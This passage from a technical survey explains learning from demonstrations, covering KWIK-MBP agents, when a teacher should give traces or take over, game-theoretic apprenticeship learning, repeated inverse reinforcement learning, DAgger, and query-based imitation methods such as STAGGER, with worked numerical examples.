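| Switches on | Learner's answer | Lamp | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 and 4 | lights | dark | 1, 3 and 4 are irrelevant |
| 2 and 6 | I don't know | lights | 2 or 6 is relevant, perhaps both |
| 6 | I don't know | dark | 6 is irrelevant, so 2 is relevant |
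| 5 | I don't know | lights | 5 is relevant |

The learner has found the rule with one mistake and three "I don't know" answers. Each mistake settles at least three switches, so with n switches the learner makes at most n/3 mistakes. If it makes M mistakes, it says "I don't know" at most 3n/2 − 3M times. With 30 switches, a learner that makes 10 mistakes says "I don't know" at most 15 times, and one that makes no mistakes says it at most 45 times. On the same problem, a mistake-bound learner could make 30 mistakes, and a KWIK learner could say "I don't know" more than a billion times.

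A learner can replace only some of its mistakes with "I don't know" answers before those answers become too frequent. Demaine and Zadimoghaddam (2013), in *Learning Disjunctions*, proved that any algorithm whose mistakes grow more slowly than n/log n must output "I don't know" more than polynomially often. To stay within a polynomial number of these answers, a learner of disjunctions therefore has to risk a fair number of wrong predictions.

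Walsh and colleagues extended the definition to noisy observations and called the result KWIK-MBP. It requires both the number of mistakes and the number of "I don't know" answers to stay polynomial with probability at least 1 − δ.

### Two readings of one model

The agent built on such learners, KWIK-MBP-Agent, treats their predictions as correct when it plans. Wherever a learner outputs "I don't know", the agent substitutes the largest possible reward, Rmax, and a transition to an imaginary state that gives Rmax at every step, as R-max does. The planner therefore favors actions whose outcomes the learners don't predict and avoids actions they predict will fail.

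In the lock example, only switches 1 and 3 of the five matter. The algorithm for disjunctions can learn this conjunction if one swaps on with off and success with failure. The agent starts by assuming, correctly, that the lock opens with all five switches on. When only switch 5 is off, the learner outputs "I don't know", so the agent tries that setting. The lock opens, and the agent learns that switch 5 doesn't matter. It needs at most seven such trials to learn which of the five switches matter, without any demonstrations. The pessimistic agent of 2010 could have needed a teacher's trace for each irrelevant switch.

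The result is different for an ordinary combination lock, where each switch has its own correct position. The learner starts with ten conditions, which require each of the five switches to be both on and off, so every setting violates five of them. The learner therefore predicts "stays shut" for every setting, and the agent needs a trace.

### Why the agent reports what it expects to earn

A teacher who sees only the agent's performance can't tell whether the agent is exploring or has no plan, because it does badly in both cases.

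Walsh and colleagues give an example in which an action works if at least one of several facts holds. The disjunction learner predicts success by default, so the agent tries the action, fails, and learns from the failure. A teacher who responds to poor performance would provide a trace of the action succeeding. The learner had already predicted success, so the agent learns nothing from the trace about when the action works.

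Their remedy is to have the agent report one number before each episode: U_A, the total reward its model predicts for its own policy. An agent that is about to explore reports a high number, and an agent without a plan reports a low one. The teacher, who knows the value V_T of their own policy, gives a trace if

U_A < V_T − ((k − 1)/k) × ε.

The designer chooses a k of at least 2, and the learners must be precise enough that, once they have learned the model, its values are within ε/k of the true values. In this protocol the teacher gives the trace before the agent acts, while the 2010 teacher waited until the agent had failed.

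Walsh and colleagues chose to have the agent report its expected value because this is a single number that any MDP provides. The agent could instead report its probability of reaching the goal, or hand over its entire model for correction, as in an equivalence query.

### The rule in numbers

Suppose V_T = 10, ε = 1 and k = 4. The agent is good enough if its true value, V_A, is at least 9. Its model should be accurate to within 0.25, and the teacher gives a trace if the agent reports a value below 9.25.

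If the agent reports a value of at least 9.25 and its estimate is accurate to within 0.25, then V_A is at least 9 and the agent doesn't need a trace. If it reports less than 9.25, the teacher's policy must also have a value below 9.25 under the agent's model, because otherwise the planner would have chosen that policy. The policy's true value is 10, so the model underestimates it by more than 0.75, and the trace will probably include something the agent predicts wrongly.

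The proof goes through the explore, exploit and explain episodes of the 2010 lemma and checks the rule in each.

| Reported U_A | True V_A | Kind of episode | Trace? | Why this is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | 8.6 | explain | yes | the agent needs help, and its model undervalues the teacher's policy |
| 9.5 | 9.4 | exploit | no | the agent is good enough |
| 9.1 | 9.2 | exploit | yes | the agent is good enough, but the trace still corrects its model |
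| 10.5 | 4 | explore | no | the agent's own run is likely to expose the error |
| 9.4 | 9.9 | explore | no | the agent does better than it expects |
| 6 | 3 | explore | yes | the model overrates the agent's policy but also undervalues the teacher's |

The row with 9.1 and 9.2 shows the drawback of using a report. The teacher doesn't know V_A, so they can't tell this agent from one whose true value is 8.9.

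Every trace in the table results from a model that undervalues the teacher's policy. Walsh and colleagues call a wrong prediction pessimistic if it makes the model undervalue some policy by more than ε/k. They prove that the TI bound is polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ, 1/(1 − γ) and P, the number of pessimistic mistakes. "I don't know" answers never add to P, because the agent replaces them with the best conceivable outcome. Mistakes that only make the model overestimate a policy's value don't add to P either. The disjunction learner with 30 switches can make ten mistakes, but all of them are false predictions of success, so they require no demonstrations.

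A larger k lowers the teacher's threshold, from 9.5 at k = 2 to 9.1 at k = 10, so an agent that is already good enough gets fewer unnecessary traces. But the model then has to be five times as accurate, which takes roughly 25 times as much data when the agent estimates probabilities. Walsh and colleagues say raising k can increase or decrease the number of traces, depending on the problem.

The rule has two weaknesses that the TI bound doesn't reflect. First, it keeps the teacher away when the agent most overrates its plan. If the agent expects a prize behind the door to the lift shaft, it reports a high number and gets no warning. Second, the rule depends on the designer's hypothesis class. For the lock that opens when an odd number of switches are on, the conjunction learner ended up with no conditions and predicted that every setting would work. An agent with that model reports the full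 value every day, fails every day, and never receives another trace, although a teacher who watched its performance would notice the failures.

### Blocks, a wumpus and berries

The first experiment reused the noisy blocks world and the teacher who chose unreliable actions half the time. This time the teacher followed a rule for when to give a trace, instead of giving one after every episode, so the number of traces measures how many each agent needed.

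The pure KWIK agent always reported a high expected value, so it never received a trace, and it spent a number of steps exponential in the number of facts looking for the preconditions. MBP-Agent learned the preconditions from its first trace, then used traces from several more episodes to learn how often each action works. KWIK-MBP-Agent also learned the preconditions from one trace, but it worked out the probabilities on its own. It was faster than MBP-Agent because it tried the actions it knew least about, while many of MBP-Agent's traces repeated what that agent already knew. KWIK-MBP-Agent received only two additional traces in 30 trials, at episodes 5 and 19, which Walsh and colleagues attribute to unlucky samples that made its value estimate inaccurate.

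The second experiment tested whether the agent could surpass a teacher who knew only part of the task. The setting is a row of five locations where a wumpus, a monster from an early computer game, wanders at random. The agent can move, shoot arrows or pick berries. A live wumpus gives a reward of −5, and picking a berry gives +2. The chance of killing the wumpus depends on the exact positions of the agent and the wumpus and on whether the wumpus is already dead, which makes 50 combinations. The teacher hunted as well as possible and ignored the berries.

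The KWIK agent spent most of its time exploring without success. MBP-Agent soon learned to hunt but rarely learned to pick berries, because its teacher never picked them. KWIK-MBP-Agent used a KWIK learner for the rewards and a mistake-bounded learner for the movements and shots. It explored the rewards first and found the berries. As it learned that berries were all it could collect, its reported value fell below the teacher's threshold, and the teacher began to demonstrate hunting from the second episode. The demonstrations tapered off by about the tenth episode. Between episodes 5 and 10, the agent's average reward passed that of MBP-Agent, and it ended up both killing the wumpus and picking berries.

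In this experiment, Walsh and colleagues decided what the agent would explore and what it would leave to the teacher. The effects of shooting are KWIK-learnable in principle, but the researchers judged that trying every combination would take too long, so they chose a learner that predicts "no change" when it has little data. The teacher's rule then worked as intended, but it would not have corrected a bad choice of learner, such as one that predicts "no reward" for untried berries.

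### A teacher who only watches

Walsh and colleagues also describe a variant for cases where the agent can't report an expected value or the teacher can't interpret one. The teacher watches the agent for m episodes from the same start, averages the total rewards, and applies the same threshold to that average.

The teacher has to watch long enough for the agent to finish exploring. Walsh and colleagues use the term "zone of tractable exploration" for the part of the environment that an agent can learn alone with polynomially many poor steps. The first part of the watching period m covers the poor steps the agent may take in this zone, and the second part contains enough runs to estimate V_A to within ε/k.

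This variant needs k to be at least 4 because there are now two errors. The observed average can differ from V_A by up to ε/k, and V_A can differ from U_A by up to another ε/k. With V_T = 10, ε = 1 and k = 4, suppose the teacher observes an average of 9.2 and gives a trace. V_A may be as high as 9.45, and U_A as high as 9.7. The teacher's policy then has a value of at most 9.7 in the model, which is still more than 0.25 too low, so the trace is likely to help. With k = 2, the threshold is 9.5 and each error can reach 0.5. If the observed average is 9.4, U_A could be as high as 10.4, which is above V_T, and the trace might contain nothing new.

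Suppose the total reward of a run can vary over a range of 10. By the standard formula, the teacher would have to watch about 3,000 runs before every decision to estimate V_A to within 0.25 with 95% confidence. With the agent's report, the teacher doesn't need to watch any of these runs.

*Generalist Meets Specialists* (2026) uses a simpler rule of the same type to train an AI system that analyses traffic scenes. Here too, the system first practises alone, by reinforcement learning. A teacher then solves only the questions on which the system's average reward is still below 0.8, and the system trains on the solutions that pass a set of checks. The threshold is fixed, and no theorem limits the number of demonstrations.

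In *AI Assistants Overassist*, Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) measured how much a teacher gains from knowing how the student will do. Language models played both roles on 1,500 problems in mathematics, debugging and brain teasers. The student solved 43% of them alone. Teachers that saw the student's reasoning a few words at a time stepped in on 90% of the problems, usually early. Teachers that saw the complete reasoning and whether the answer was right stepped in on 54%, and on fewer than 3% of the problems the student would have solved. Their interventions also helped more, with a net gain of 30 correct answers per 100 interventions instead of 20. A teacher normally can't know the outcome in advance, so these figures show the most that better information could achieve in this setting.

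*Proximal State Nudging* (2026) estimates where help is worthwhile by comparing the expected reward from a given state with and without an expert's help. The difference is small when the task is very easy or so hard that help makes no difference. This measure needs no model of the student, so it also works for people who are learning a skill.

### Taking over when the loss is large enough

A teacher who can interrupt has to judge single actions before the episode ends. The obvious rule, taking over whenever the agent's action differs from the teacher's, can stop the agent from learning useful behavior. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a cautious teacher in a car behind a slow vehicle. The teacher blocks every attempt to overtake, so the agent never learns to do it.

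Xue and colleagues instead let the teacher take over when the agent's action would lower the expected reward by more than ε, assuming that the teacher drives from then on. This is the same comparison that Walsh and colleagues used in 2010 to decide when to give a trace. The expected total reward of the agent and teacher acting together is then at least

J(teacher) − (1 − β)ε/(1 − γ),

where J is the expected total reward and β, between 0 and 1, measures how much of the disagreement between the two policies the takeovers cover. The margin applies to every step, so small losses can add up. With γ = 0.99, a margin of 0.01 permits a total shortfall of up to 1. Under the rule that compares actions, the corresponding bound grows with 1/(1 − γ)², and the teacher's ability also limits how well the pair can do.

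In simulated control tasks, agents trained with the new rule outperformed their imperfect teachers. The bound covers only the agent and teacher together, so the agent may do worse once the teacher has left. Like the 2010 test, the rule may also stop a manoeuvre that only the agent could complete.

### Showing only the part the agent can't find

The agent often needs less than a whole trace. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that learn mathematics by trial and error. A common training method compares the rewards of several attempts at the same problem. If all the attempts fail, their rewards are the same and the model learns nothing, like the lone agent at the combination lock. One small model, given 32 attempts at each problem, found no correct solution for more than half the problems in a standard training set. Rewarding the model for varying its attempts didn't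 make the hard problems solvable, and when easier problems were added to the training, the model improved mainly on those.

Qu and colleagues showed the model the beginning of a correct solution and let it find the rest, without training it to copy that beginning. The model solved 10% more of the hard training problems than with standard training, and it could then solve them without the hint. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) applies the idea to 147 problems that a model had failed in all 64 attempts. Under ordinary training, most such problems never produced a learning signal. They began to produce one when the model was given part of a teacher's trace as a hint, which the method then shortens until the model works alone.

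A teacher can help even if it can't finish the task itself. In *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent must cross slippery ice with holes in it. A standard algorithm without a teacher never left the start. The teacher plans the shortest route but ignores the slipping, so it always falls into a hole. The agent kept the teacher's general route, learned to steer around the holes, and reached the goal in 98.5% of episodes. Three other ways of using the same teacher reached 28% at most. The teacher's runs made this exploration possible, although hardly any of them would meet the definition of a valid trace once the agent had begun to succeed.

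### Lessons instead of performances

All the bounds so far assume that the teacher simply performs the task. In *Dynamic Teaching in Sequential Decision Making Environments* (2012), Walsh and Goschin asked how much less a teacher would have to show if they chose examples for their teaching value. For instance, a good billiards player makes a poor model for a beginner because good players set up easy shots for themselves, so the beginner sees few hard ones.

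The analysis starts from the teaching dimension, the smallest number of examples that rules out every hypothesis except the true one. Suppose a lock has 20 switches and only switches 1 and 3 matter. Three examples are enough: the teacher opens the lock with only those two on, then shows that it stays shut when either of them is off. A teacher who simply performs the task might need 18 traces, one for each irrelevant switch. If turning a switch off loses a point, a good performer leaves the irrelevant ones as they are, but a good instructor accepts the loss to show that they don't matter.

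One example is enough if the agent knows it is getting an optimal lesson. When it sees the lock open with only switches 1 and 3 on, it can infer that both are necessary, since the teacher would have turned off any unnecessary switch.

Other classes show similar reductions in the number of examples. Suppose the next state of each of n lights depends on one other light, and the agent knows which. A performer may need about n examples, because successive demonstrations may differ in only one light. An instructor needs only two, since it can show any setting and then the same setting with every light flipped.

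Random outcomes are harder to teach, but the teacher can save time here too. In the earlier calculation, estimating how often a door jams to within 0.05 took 738 tries, and this number grows with 1/ε². A teacher who knows the true frequency can stop as soon as the observed share is close enough to it. If the agent knows that the teacher does this, the expected number of tries grows only with 1/ε. Walsh and Goschin proved this for normally distributed observations and found the same pattern in simulated coin flips.

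In a real environment, the teacher also has to get to the states they want to show. Walsh and Goschin prove that finding the shortest lesson is NP-hard, so no known method solves all large cases efficiently. In their proof, the agent has to learn the rewards at a number of cities, so the shortest lesson is the shortest tour of those cities. *The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning* (2020) shows that the problem is similarly hard for a teacher who teaches through rewards. In practice, Walsh and Goschin pick informative examples one at a time and then visit whichever is nearest.

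In the taxi world, this method taught the preconditions of every action in 63 steps, or 45 if the agent drew inferences from the teacher's choices. The teacher drove into corners, where one successful move could show that several facts were irrelevant, and deliberately attempted actions that would fail. These figures are not directly comparable with a TI bound, because Walsh and Goschin teach the complete model, while an apprentice only needs to know enough to match its teacher. An agent choosing among slot machines, for example, needs many pulls of each machine to learn every average payout, but a single pull by the teacher could identify the best one.

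An agent that copies actions without learning a model can also benefit when the teacher chooses its examples. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (2023) gives a case where demonstrations in two states determine the agent's policy in all six. Finding the smallest set of demonstrations that determines the whole policy can be hard when the states have more than two features.

People seem to adapt their demonstrations without instruction. In the experiments in *Showing versus Doing* (2026), participants who had to show a task chose paths that made the goal easier to infer, instead of the paths that suited simply doing it.

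An agent that expects examples chosen to teach can draw the wrong conclusion when the teacher is just doing the task. For example, if the teacher opens the five-switch lock at 11101, but switches 2 and 5 were on only because they started that way, the agent will infer that the lock needs all four switches that were on. Walsh and Goschin therefore require the teacher and the agent to make the same assumptions about how the teacher picks examples, including any shortcuts the teacher takes in planning the lesson.

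## What can be guaranteed when the agent never sees rewards?

MBP-Agent and related agents learn a model of the rewards, which they use to decide what to aim for and to estimate how well they can do. For many tasks, though, nobody can write the rewards down. A driving instructor can demonstrate good driving far more easily than assign a number to tailgating. An agent that sees only the teacher's actions can't measure its own reward, so a guarantee needs another basis, which can be either an assumption about the form of the hidden reward or the teacher's answers in the states the agent reaches.

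### A game against the unknown reward

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, assume that the agent knows the transitions and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and safety in a driving task. The designer defines each feature so that more of it is better. The weights are at least 0 and add up to 1, but the agent doesn't know them.

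The value of a policy is then the weighted sum of its feature totals, which are the expected amounts of each feature collected by following it. Suppose the teacher's totals are 5 for speed and 4 for safety, and the agent calculates the totals for some other policies.

| Policy | Speed | Safety | Lead over the teacher in speed | Lead in safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 5 | 4 | – | – |
| Fast | 9 | 2 | 4 | −2 |
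| Careful | 3 | 8 | −2 | 4 |
| Coin toss between fast and careful | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

If the agent always drives fast and only safety counts, it does worse than the teacher by 2. If it tosses a coin before each journey, it beats the teacher by 1 on both features, and therefore by 1 overall whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm would look for a policy that matches the teacher's totals of 5 and 4. Syed and Schapire point out that such an agent performs close to the teacher's level even when the teacher performs badly.

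They treat the problem as a game. The agent picks a mixture of policies, and an opponent picks the weights that make the agent's lead over the teacher as small as possible. The outcome under best play is

v* = max over mixtures ψ of min over weights w of [w·μ(ψ) − w·μ(teacher)],

where μ is the list of feature totals. Here v* is 1. It can never be negative, because in games of this type the order of play doesn't matter when the players may randomize. If the opponent had to choose the weights first, the agent could respond with the best policy for those weights, which is at least as good as the teacher's.

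There are far too many policies to list, so the algorithm builds the mixture step by step:

1. It gives every feature the same weight.
2. It computes the best policy for the current weights.
3. It compares that policy's totals with the teacher's and lowers the relative weight of the features on which the policy is furthest ahead.
4. After T repetitions of steps 2 and 3, it returns a mixture that picks one of the T policies at random before each run.

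In the example, choosing the fast policy in one round lowers the weight of speed, so the careful policy is the best choice in the next round. The mixture of the two policies approaches the coin toss.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the result satisfies

V(agent) ≥ V(teacher) + v* − ε.

If the agent computes its policies and totals exactly and the traces are long enough, this takes 18/(ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ) traces for k features, regardless of the number of states. With γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, values range from −10 to 10, and the agent needs about 7,900 traces for two features and about 19,000 for 1,000 features. The agent does all of this before it acts, so there are no failures to count. For unknown transitions, Syed and Schapire sketch a version that learns a model from the traces and assumes that every action the teacher rarely took leads to a dead end. The number of traces then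 also depends on the number of states and actions.

### When the features are wrong

The true reward may not be exactly a weighted sum of the chosen features. If the best such sum is off by at most ε_R in any state, the amount by which the agent may fall short of its teacher grows by 2ε_R/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, an error of 0.05 per state adds 1 to this shortfall, which is enough to cancel the guaranteed lead in the example.

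A feature with the wrong sign does more harm. Suppose the passenger dislikes speed and cares about nothing else. The teacher's value is then −5 and the coin toss's is −6, so the agent does worse than its teacher. Syed and Schapire recommend including both a feature and its negative when the designer isn't sure of the sign. A lead over the teacher in one is then a deficit in the other, so the opponent can always hold v* to zero. The agent is again guaranteed to do no worse than the teacher, but a single doubtful sign removes the guarantee that it will do better. The demonstrations provide only the baseline, and any guaranteed improvement over it comes from the designer's knowledge of the task.

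Their experiment with a simulated three-lane motorway illustrates this. One teacher drove at top speed and ignored collisions. Another drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Times off the road per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast teacher | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Agent that matches the fast teacher's totals | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Agent that plays the game against the fast teacher | fast | 0.5 | 0 |
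| Bad teacher | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Agent that matches the bad teacher's totals | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Agent that plays the game against the bad teacher | medium | 0 | 0 |
| Agent that plays the game without a teacher | medium | 0 | 0 |

The agent with the bad teacher ended up driving just like the agent without one. The agent with the fast teacher outperformed that teacher but still hit another car every two seconds, while the agent without a teacher hit none. To be no worse than the fast teacher under every possible weighting, including one where only speed counts, an agent had to match the teacher's top speed and therefore drive somewhat recklessly.

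### Corrections in a series of tasks

All the demonstrations above come before the agent acts. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead study an agent that receives a demonstration only after it does something its user would not have done. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring rewards from behaviour, but a single task can't determine the rewards because infinitely many reward functions would produce the same behaviour. The agent therefore faces a series of tasks for the same person.

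Each task has its own reward, which the agent knows, such as points for parking a car. The person also has preferences that apply to every task but are hidden from the agent, such as not boxing in the neighbours. The agent knows the transitions and proposes a policy. If the policy's value, including the hidden preferences, is more than ε below the best possible, this counts as a mistake and the person demonstrates the best policy. Otherwise the person does nothing.

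With one unknown preference, this amounts to a search by halving. Suppose an agent plans car journeys and doesn't know how its owner feels about motorways, on a scale from −1 (hates them) to 1 (loves them). The agent's first guess is 0, the midpoint. When the motorway would save time worth 0.3, the agent proposes it. The owner's true number is −0.6, so the owner objects and takes the back road. The agent then rules out everything above 0 and guesses −0.5, the midpoint of what remains. It changes its guess only when the owner objects.

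With d unknown preferences, the candidates fill a d-dimensional region, and the algorithm keeps them inside an ellipsoid, a stretched ball.

1. The agent plans as if the centre of the ellipsoid were the person's true preferences.
2. After a mistake, it cuts the ellipsoid in two through the centre. It keeps the half whose candidates favour the demonstration over the agent's plan at least as strongly as the centre did.
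3. It replaces this half with the smallest ellipsoid that contains it.

The cut never removes the true preferences, because under them the demonstration beats the agent's plan by more than ε, whereas under the centre the plan looked at least as good. The cut also keeps every candidate within ε/2 of the truth on every preference, since such candidates are too similar to the truth to reverse a difference of ε. Each mistake multiplies the ellipsoid's volume by at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))), but the volume can't fall below the minimum needed to contain these candidates, so the algorithm can make only a limited number of mistakes.

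Amin and colleagues state the bound as O(d² log(d/ε)), and their proof gives 2d(d + 1) × ln(4√d/ε). For ten preferences and ε = 0.1, this is about 1,065 mistakes. One factor of d arises because the volume must shrink by a larger factor in higher dimensions. The other arises because step 3 adds back most of the volume that the cut removed, so in ten dimensions each mistake is guaranteed to reduce the volume by only about 4%.

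They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee fewer than Ω(d log(1/ε)) mistakes. Their adversary tests one preference at a time and sets the task's reward so that the agent has about an even chance of being wrong. The agent therefore makes about d/2 mistakes in a round of d tasks, and each round halves the uncertainty about each preference. In the same example, the lower bound is roughly 20 mistakes, so the two bounds differ by about a factor of d.

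An agent that can design its own tasks needs only O(log(1/ε)) demonstrations, regardless of the number of states. It can build a task in which the person chooses in each state whether to stay or move to a reference state. Each demonstration then halves the uncertainty about every state's reward at once.

Because a single run doesn't reveal a policy's value, Amin and colleagues also analyse a version in which the person objects when the agent takes an action more than ε worse than the best one, then demonstrates from that state instead of from the start. Single runs are noisy, so the agent collects a batch of corrections before each cut, and the bound grows to roughly d²/ε².

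The argument requires only that the demonstration beat the agent's plan by more than ε, so it also holds for a suboptimal teacher who is better than the agent. But if a demonstration is worse than the agent's plan, the cut can remove the true preferences, and the algorithm cannot restore them.

### Copying and compounding errors

The simplest way to learn without rewards is to copy the teacher. In behaviour cloning, the agent treats the teacher's traces as states labelled with the right action and learns to predict the action from the state. It needs no features and no model of the environment.

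The agent learns from the states its teacher visits, but its own actions determine which states it faces later. Suppose it errs in 1% of the teacher's states, and a run lasts 100 steps. If errors had no further effect, it would make one error per run on average. But an error can take it to a state the teacher never visited, where it has no examples to follow. If it then errs on every remaining step, it makes about 37 errors per run on average. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a general upper bound of T²ε on the extra cost over T steps, where ε is the agent's error rate on the teacher's states.

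Their remedy was DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The agent first learns from the teacher's traces. Then it acts on its own, and the teacher labels each state the agent reached with the action they would have taken there. The agent adds these labeled states to its data, retrains on all of it and repeats the process. Its examples now include the states that its own errors lead to.

The agent's shortfall relative to the teacher drops to about uTε, where ε is now the error rate of the best available policy on the states collected, and u is the largest shortfall one wrong action can cause if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. On a wide road, a driver can correct a small swerve within seconds, so u is small and the shortfall grows in proportion to T. Next to a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before. *Physical AI* notes that the guarantee also depends on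 what error rate is achievable. If no policy the agent can learn fits the labels well, ε stays high however many labels the agent collects.

DAgger also asks a lot of the teacher, who has to label every step of every run.

### Asking only when the answer could matter

Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, reduce the number of labels by letting the agent decide when to ask the teacher. Their teacher is also noisy and may give different answers in the same state. The agent must match the policy that always takes the teacher's most likely answer. A state's margin is the difference in probability between the teacher's most likely and second most likely answers, so it is large where the teacher is sure.

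The agent tracks which models of the teacher still fit the answers so far. It asks only when its uncertainty could change which answer ranks highest. If the left door scores well above the others under every plausible model, the agent opens it without asking. Asking resembles the KWIK learner's "I don't know", except that the agent still acts and gets the label afterwards.

Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of queries is at most

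H × Σ T_h(ε) + (H/ε²) × Σ Reg_h × E_h,

where both sums run over the H steps of an episode. T_h(ε) is the number of episodes in which the target policy would be in a state with a margin of ε or less at step h. Reg_h measures how hard it is to predict the teacher's answers, and is at most about the logarithm of the number of candidate models. E_h, the eluder dimension, measures how long a sequence of states can keep surprising a learner that has fitted all the earlier ones. The bound on regret is the same without E_h.

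If the teacher's preferred route never passes through a state where they are nearly undecided, the first sum is zero, and neither bound grows with the number of episodes, apart from logarithmic factors. This limits the agent's total shortfall over its lifetime, much as a mistake bound does when rewards are visible. For example, a teacher who is unsure what to do in a skid doesn't weaken the bound if their own driving doesn't lead to skids.

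When the teacher is noisy, the agent has to be able to ask the teacher what to do. Sekhari and colleagues construct a task in which the number of recordings an agent needs grows as 2^H if it has only recordings. The reason is probably the same as in the corridor, where a teacher who picks the correct door three times in four gets through 20 rooms about once in 315 attempts, so the recordings contain hardly anything about the last rooms. An agent that can ask needs only a few answers in each room to find the most frequent one.

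A simplified version, tested on a cart that must balance a pole, learned more slowly than DAgger but made far fewer queries. The exact algorithm is practical only for simple classes of models, because computing the agent's uncertainty requires searching through all the models that still fit the data.

### How much is one answer worth?

For teachers without noise, the case for asking became weaker in 2024. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which selects the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable. If the teacher always takes the same action in the same state, and the teacher's policy is among the candidates, then with probability at least 1 − δ

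V(teacher) − V(agent) ≤ 8R × ln(2|Π|/δ)/n,

where n is the number of traces, |Π| the number of candidate policies and R the largest total reward of an episode. With 1,000 candidates, R = 1 and δ = 0.05, about 850 traces bring the shortfall below 0.1, whether an episode has ten steps or 10,000.

The proof avoids compounding by looking at whole episodes. The copy and the teacher take the same actions and pass through the same states until they first disagree, so the probability of at least one disagreement in an episode is the same whichever of them is acting. Disagreeing can lower an episode's total reward by at most R. The older T²ε bound remains correct for a given error rate per step. But with the logarithmic loss, the probability of any disagreement in an episode is at most of order ln(|Π|/δ)/n, so this bound doesn't multiply an error rate per step by the episode's length. If one rule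 applies at every step, |Π| doesn't grow with that length either.

Foster and colleagues also prove that querying the teacher can't improve on this in general. In an environment with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, every method has a shortfall of at least order H/n, even if it can query the teacher at every step and errors are easy to repair. Queries still help when the agent has to learn a separate rule for each step. For teachers who vary their actions, the number of demonstrations must grow faster as the permitted shortfall ε shrinks. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) lists a lower bound of order 1/ε², so halving ε requires about four times as many demonstrations.

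This result is stated in traces, so one labelled run of 1,000 steps counts the same as one recorded demonstration. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) counts labelled states instead. A recorded state with its action counts as 1, and a query counts as C, which is at least 1 because a query interrupts the teacher. Their algorithm, STAGGER, runs the agent's current policy and asks the teacher about one state picked at random from the run. It updates the policy before the next run, so each answer can affect which state it asks about next.

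Their theorem makes the same assumptions about the teacher as the bound above. After N queries, with probability at least 1 − δ,

V(teacher) − V(agent) ≤ μH × (ln B + 2 ln(1/δ))/N,

where B is the number of candidate policies and μ is the most that one wrong action can cost if the teacher acts from then on, like u in DAgger's bound. For the same total cost, the corresponding bound for behaviour cloning is of order RH × ln B/(CN). Asking has the better guarantee when C is much smaller than R/μ.

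In an example episode, each of 100 steps is worth up to 1 (R = 100), and a wrong action lowers the total reward by at most 2 (μ = 2). With 1,000 candidates and δ = 0.05, STAGGER needs at most 516 answers from the teacher to come within 5 of the teacher's value. The bound for behaviour cloning requires about 1,700 traces, which contain 170,000 labelled states. Part of this difference comes from looser constants in the behaviour cloning bound, but R/μ alone is 50. If one wrong action can lose the whole episode's reward, μ equals R and the advantage disappears.

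### On the edge of a cliff

Recordings and questions provide different information, and Li and Zhang construct an environment in which an agent needs both. The teacher drives along a cliff edge, where any wrong action makes the agent fall off permanently. Occasionally, the driver ends up on a safe slope by chance. The right action there leads back to the edge, and a wrong one leads to a rest area. The agent can leave the rest area only if it knows how, and the teacher never goes there.

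An agent with only recordings learns the edge well, but it has to see nearly every state on the slope, because a single error there strands it in the rest area, which appears in no recording. An agent with only queries keeps falling off the cliff before it has seen much of the edge.

WARM-STAGGER, the combined method, first discards every policy that contradicts the recordings and then asks questions as STAGGER does. It learns to stay on the edge from the recordings and learns how to leave the rest area from one question asked there. With S states, it needs about S/H recordings and a constant number of questions to match the teacher exactly. Behaviour cloning can lose a fixed share of the reward even after a number of recordings proportional to S, and so can STAGGER after a number of questions proportional to HS. In a simulation with 200 edge states and 1,000 slope states, behaviour cloning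 still did poorly when its recordings covered 80% of the slope. All three methods assume that a new episode follows every fall.

Li and Zhang also tested STAGGER in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, on four walking and hopping robots, with neural networks as teachers and episodes of 1,000 steps. STAGGER matched or outperformed behaviour cloning on several of the robots with half as many labels. The gains were smaller on the easier two, Ant and Hopper. On Walker, asking the teacher appeared worthwhile even when each answer counted as three recorded labels.

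For the combined method, they set a budget of 400 labels for Ant and Hopper and 1,200 for Walker and HalfCheetah, and used between an eighth and a half of it for recordings. When a question counted as one recorded label, the combination did about as well as STAGGER. When a question counted as two, a suitable split did better than either source alone on all four robots. The theorems don't cover the continuous movements of these robots. The teacher was also a network that labels states on request, and a person would have less patience for that task.

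### When the agent can't copy the teacher exactly

The bounds for behaviour cloning and STAGGER assume that the teacher's policy is among the agent's candidate policies. A small model that learns from a large one often can't meet this condition. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) show in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* that a weaker condition is enough if the agent can query the teacher. The agent then only needs to be able to represent the teacher's value function, which gives the expected reward of each action if the teacher continues from there.

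Learning a value function can be much easier than copying the teacher exactly. Suppose each of 20 rooms has two equally good doors, and the teacher has a favourite in each room. An agent that copies the teacher must identify one of about a million policies, but a single value function, which rates all the doors the same, is correct whichever doors the teacher prefers.

The OVI algorithm learns one step of the episode at a time. It runs the policy learned so far up to that step and asks the teacher what to do there. It then plays a game similar to Syed and Schapire's. An opponent picks the candidate value function that most favours the teacher's answers over the agent's choices, and the agent shifts towards the actions to which that function assigns high values. The number of queries grows with H⁵/ε⁴ and with the logarithm of the number of candidate value functions, but does not depend on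 the number of policies.

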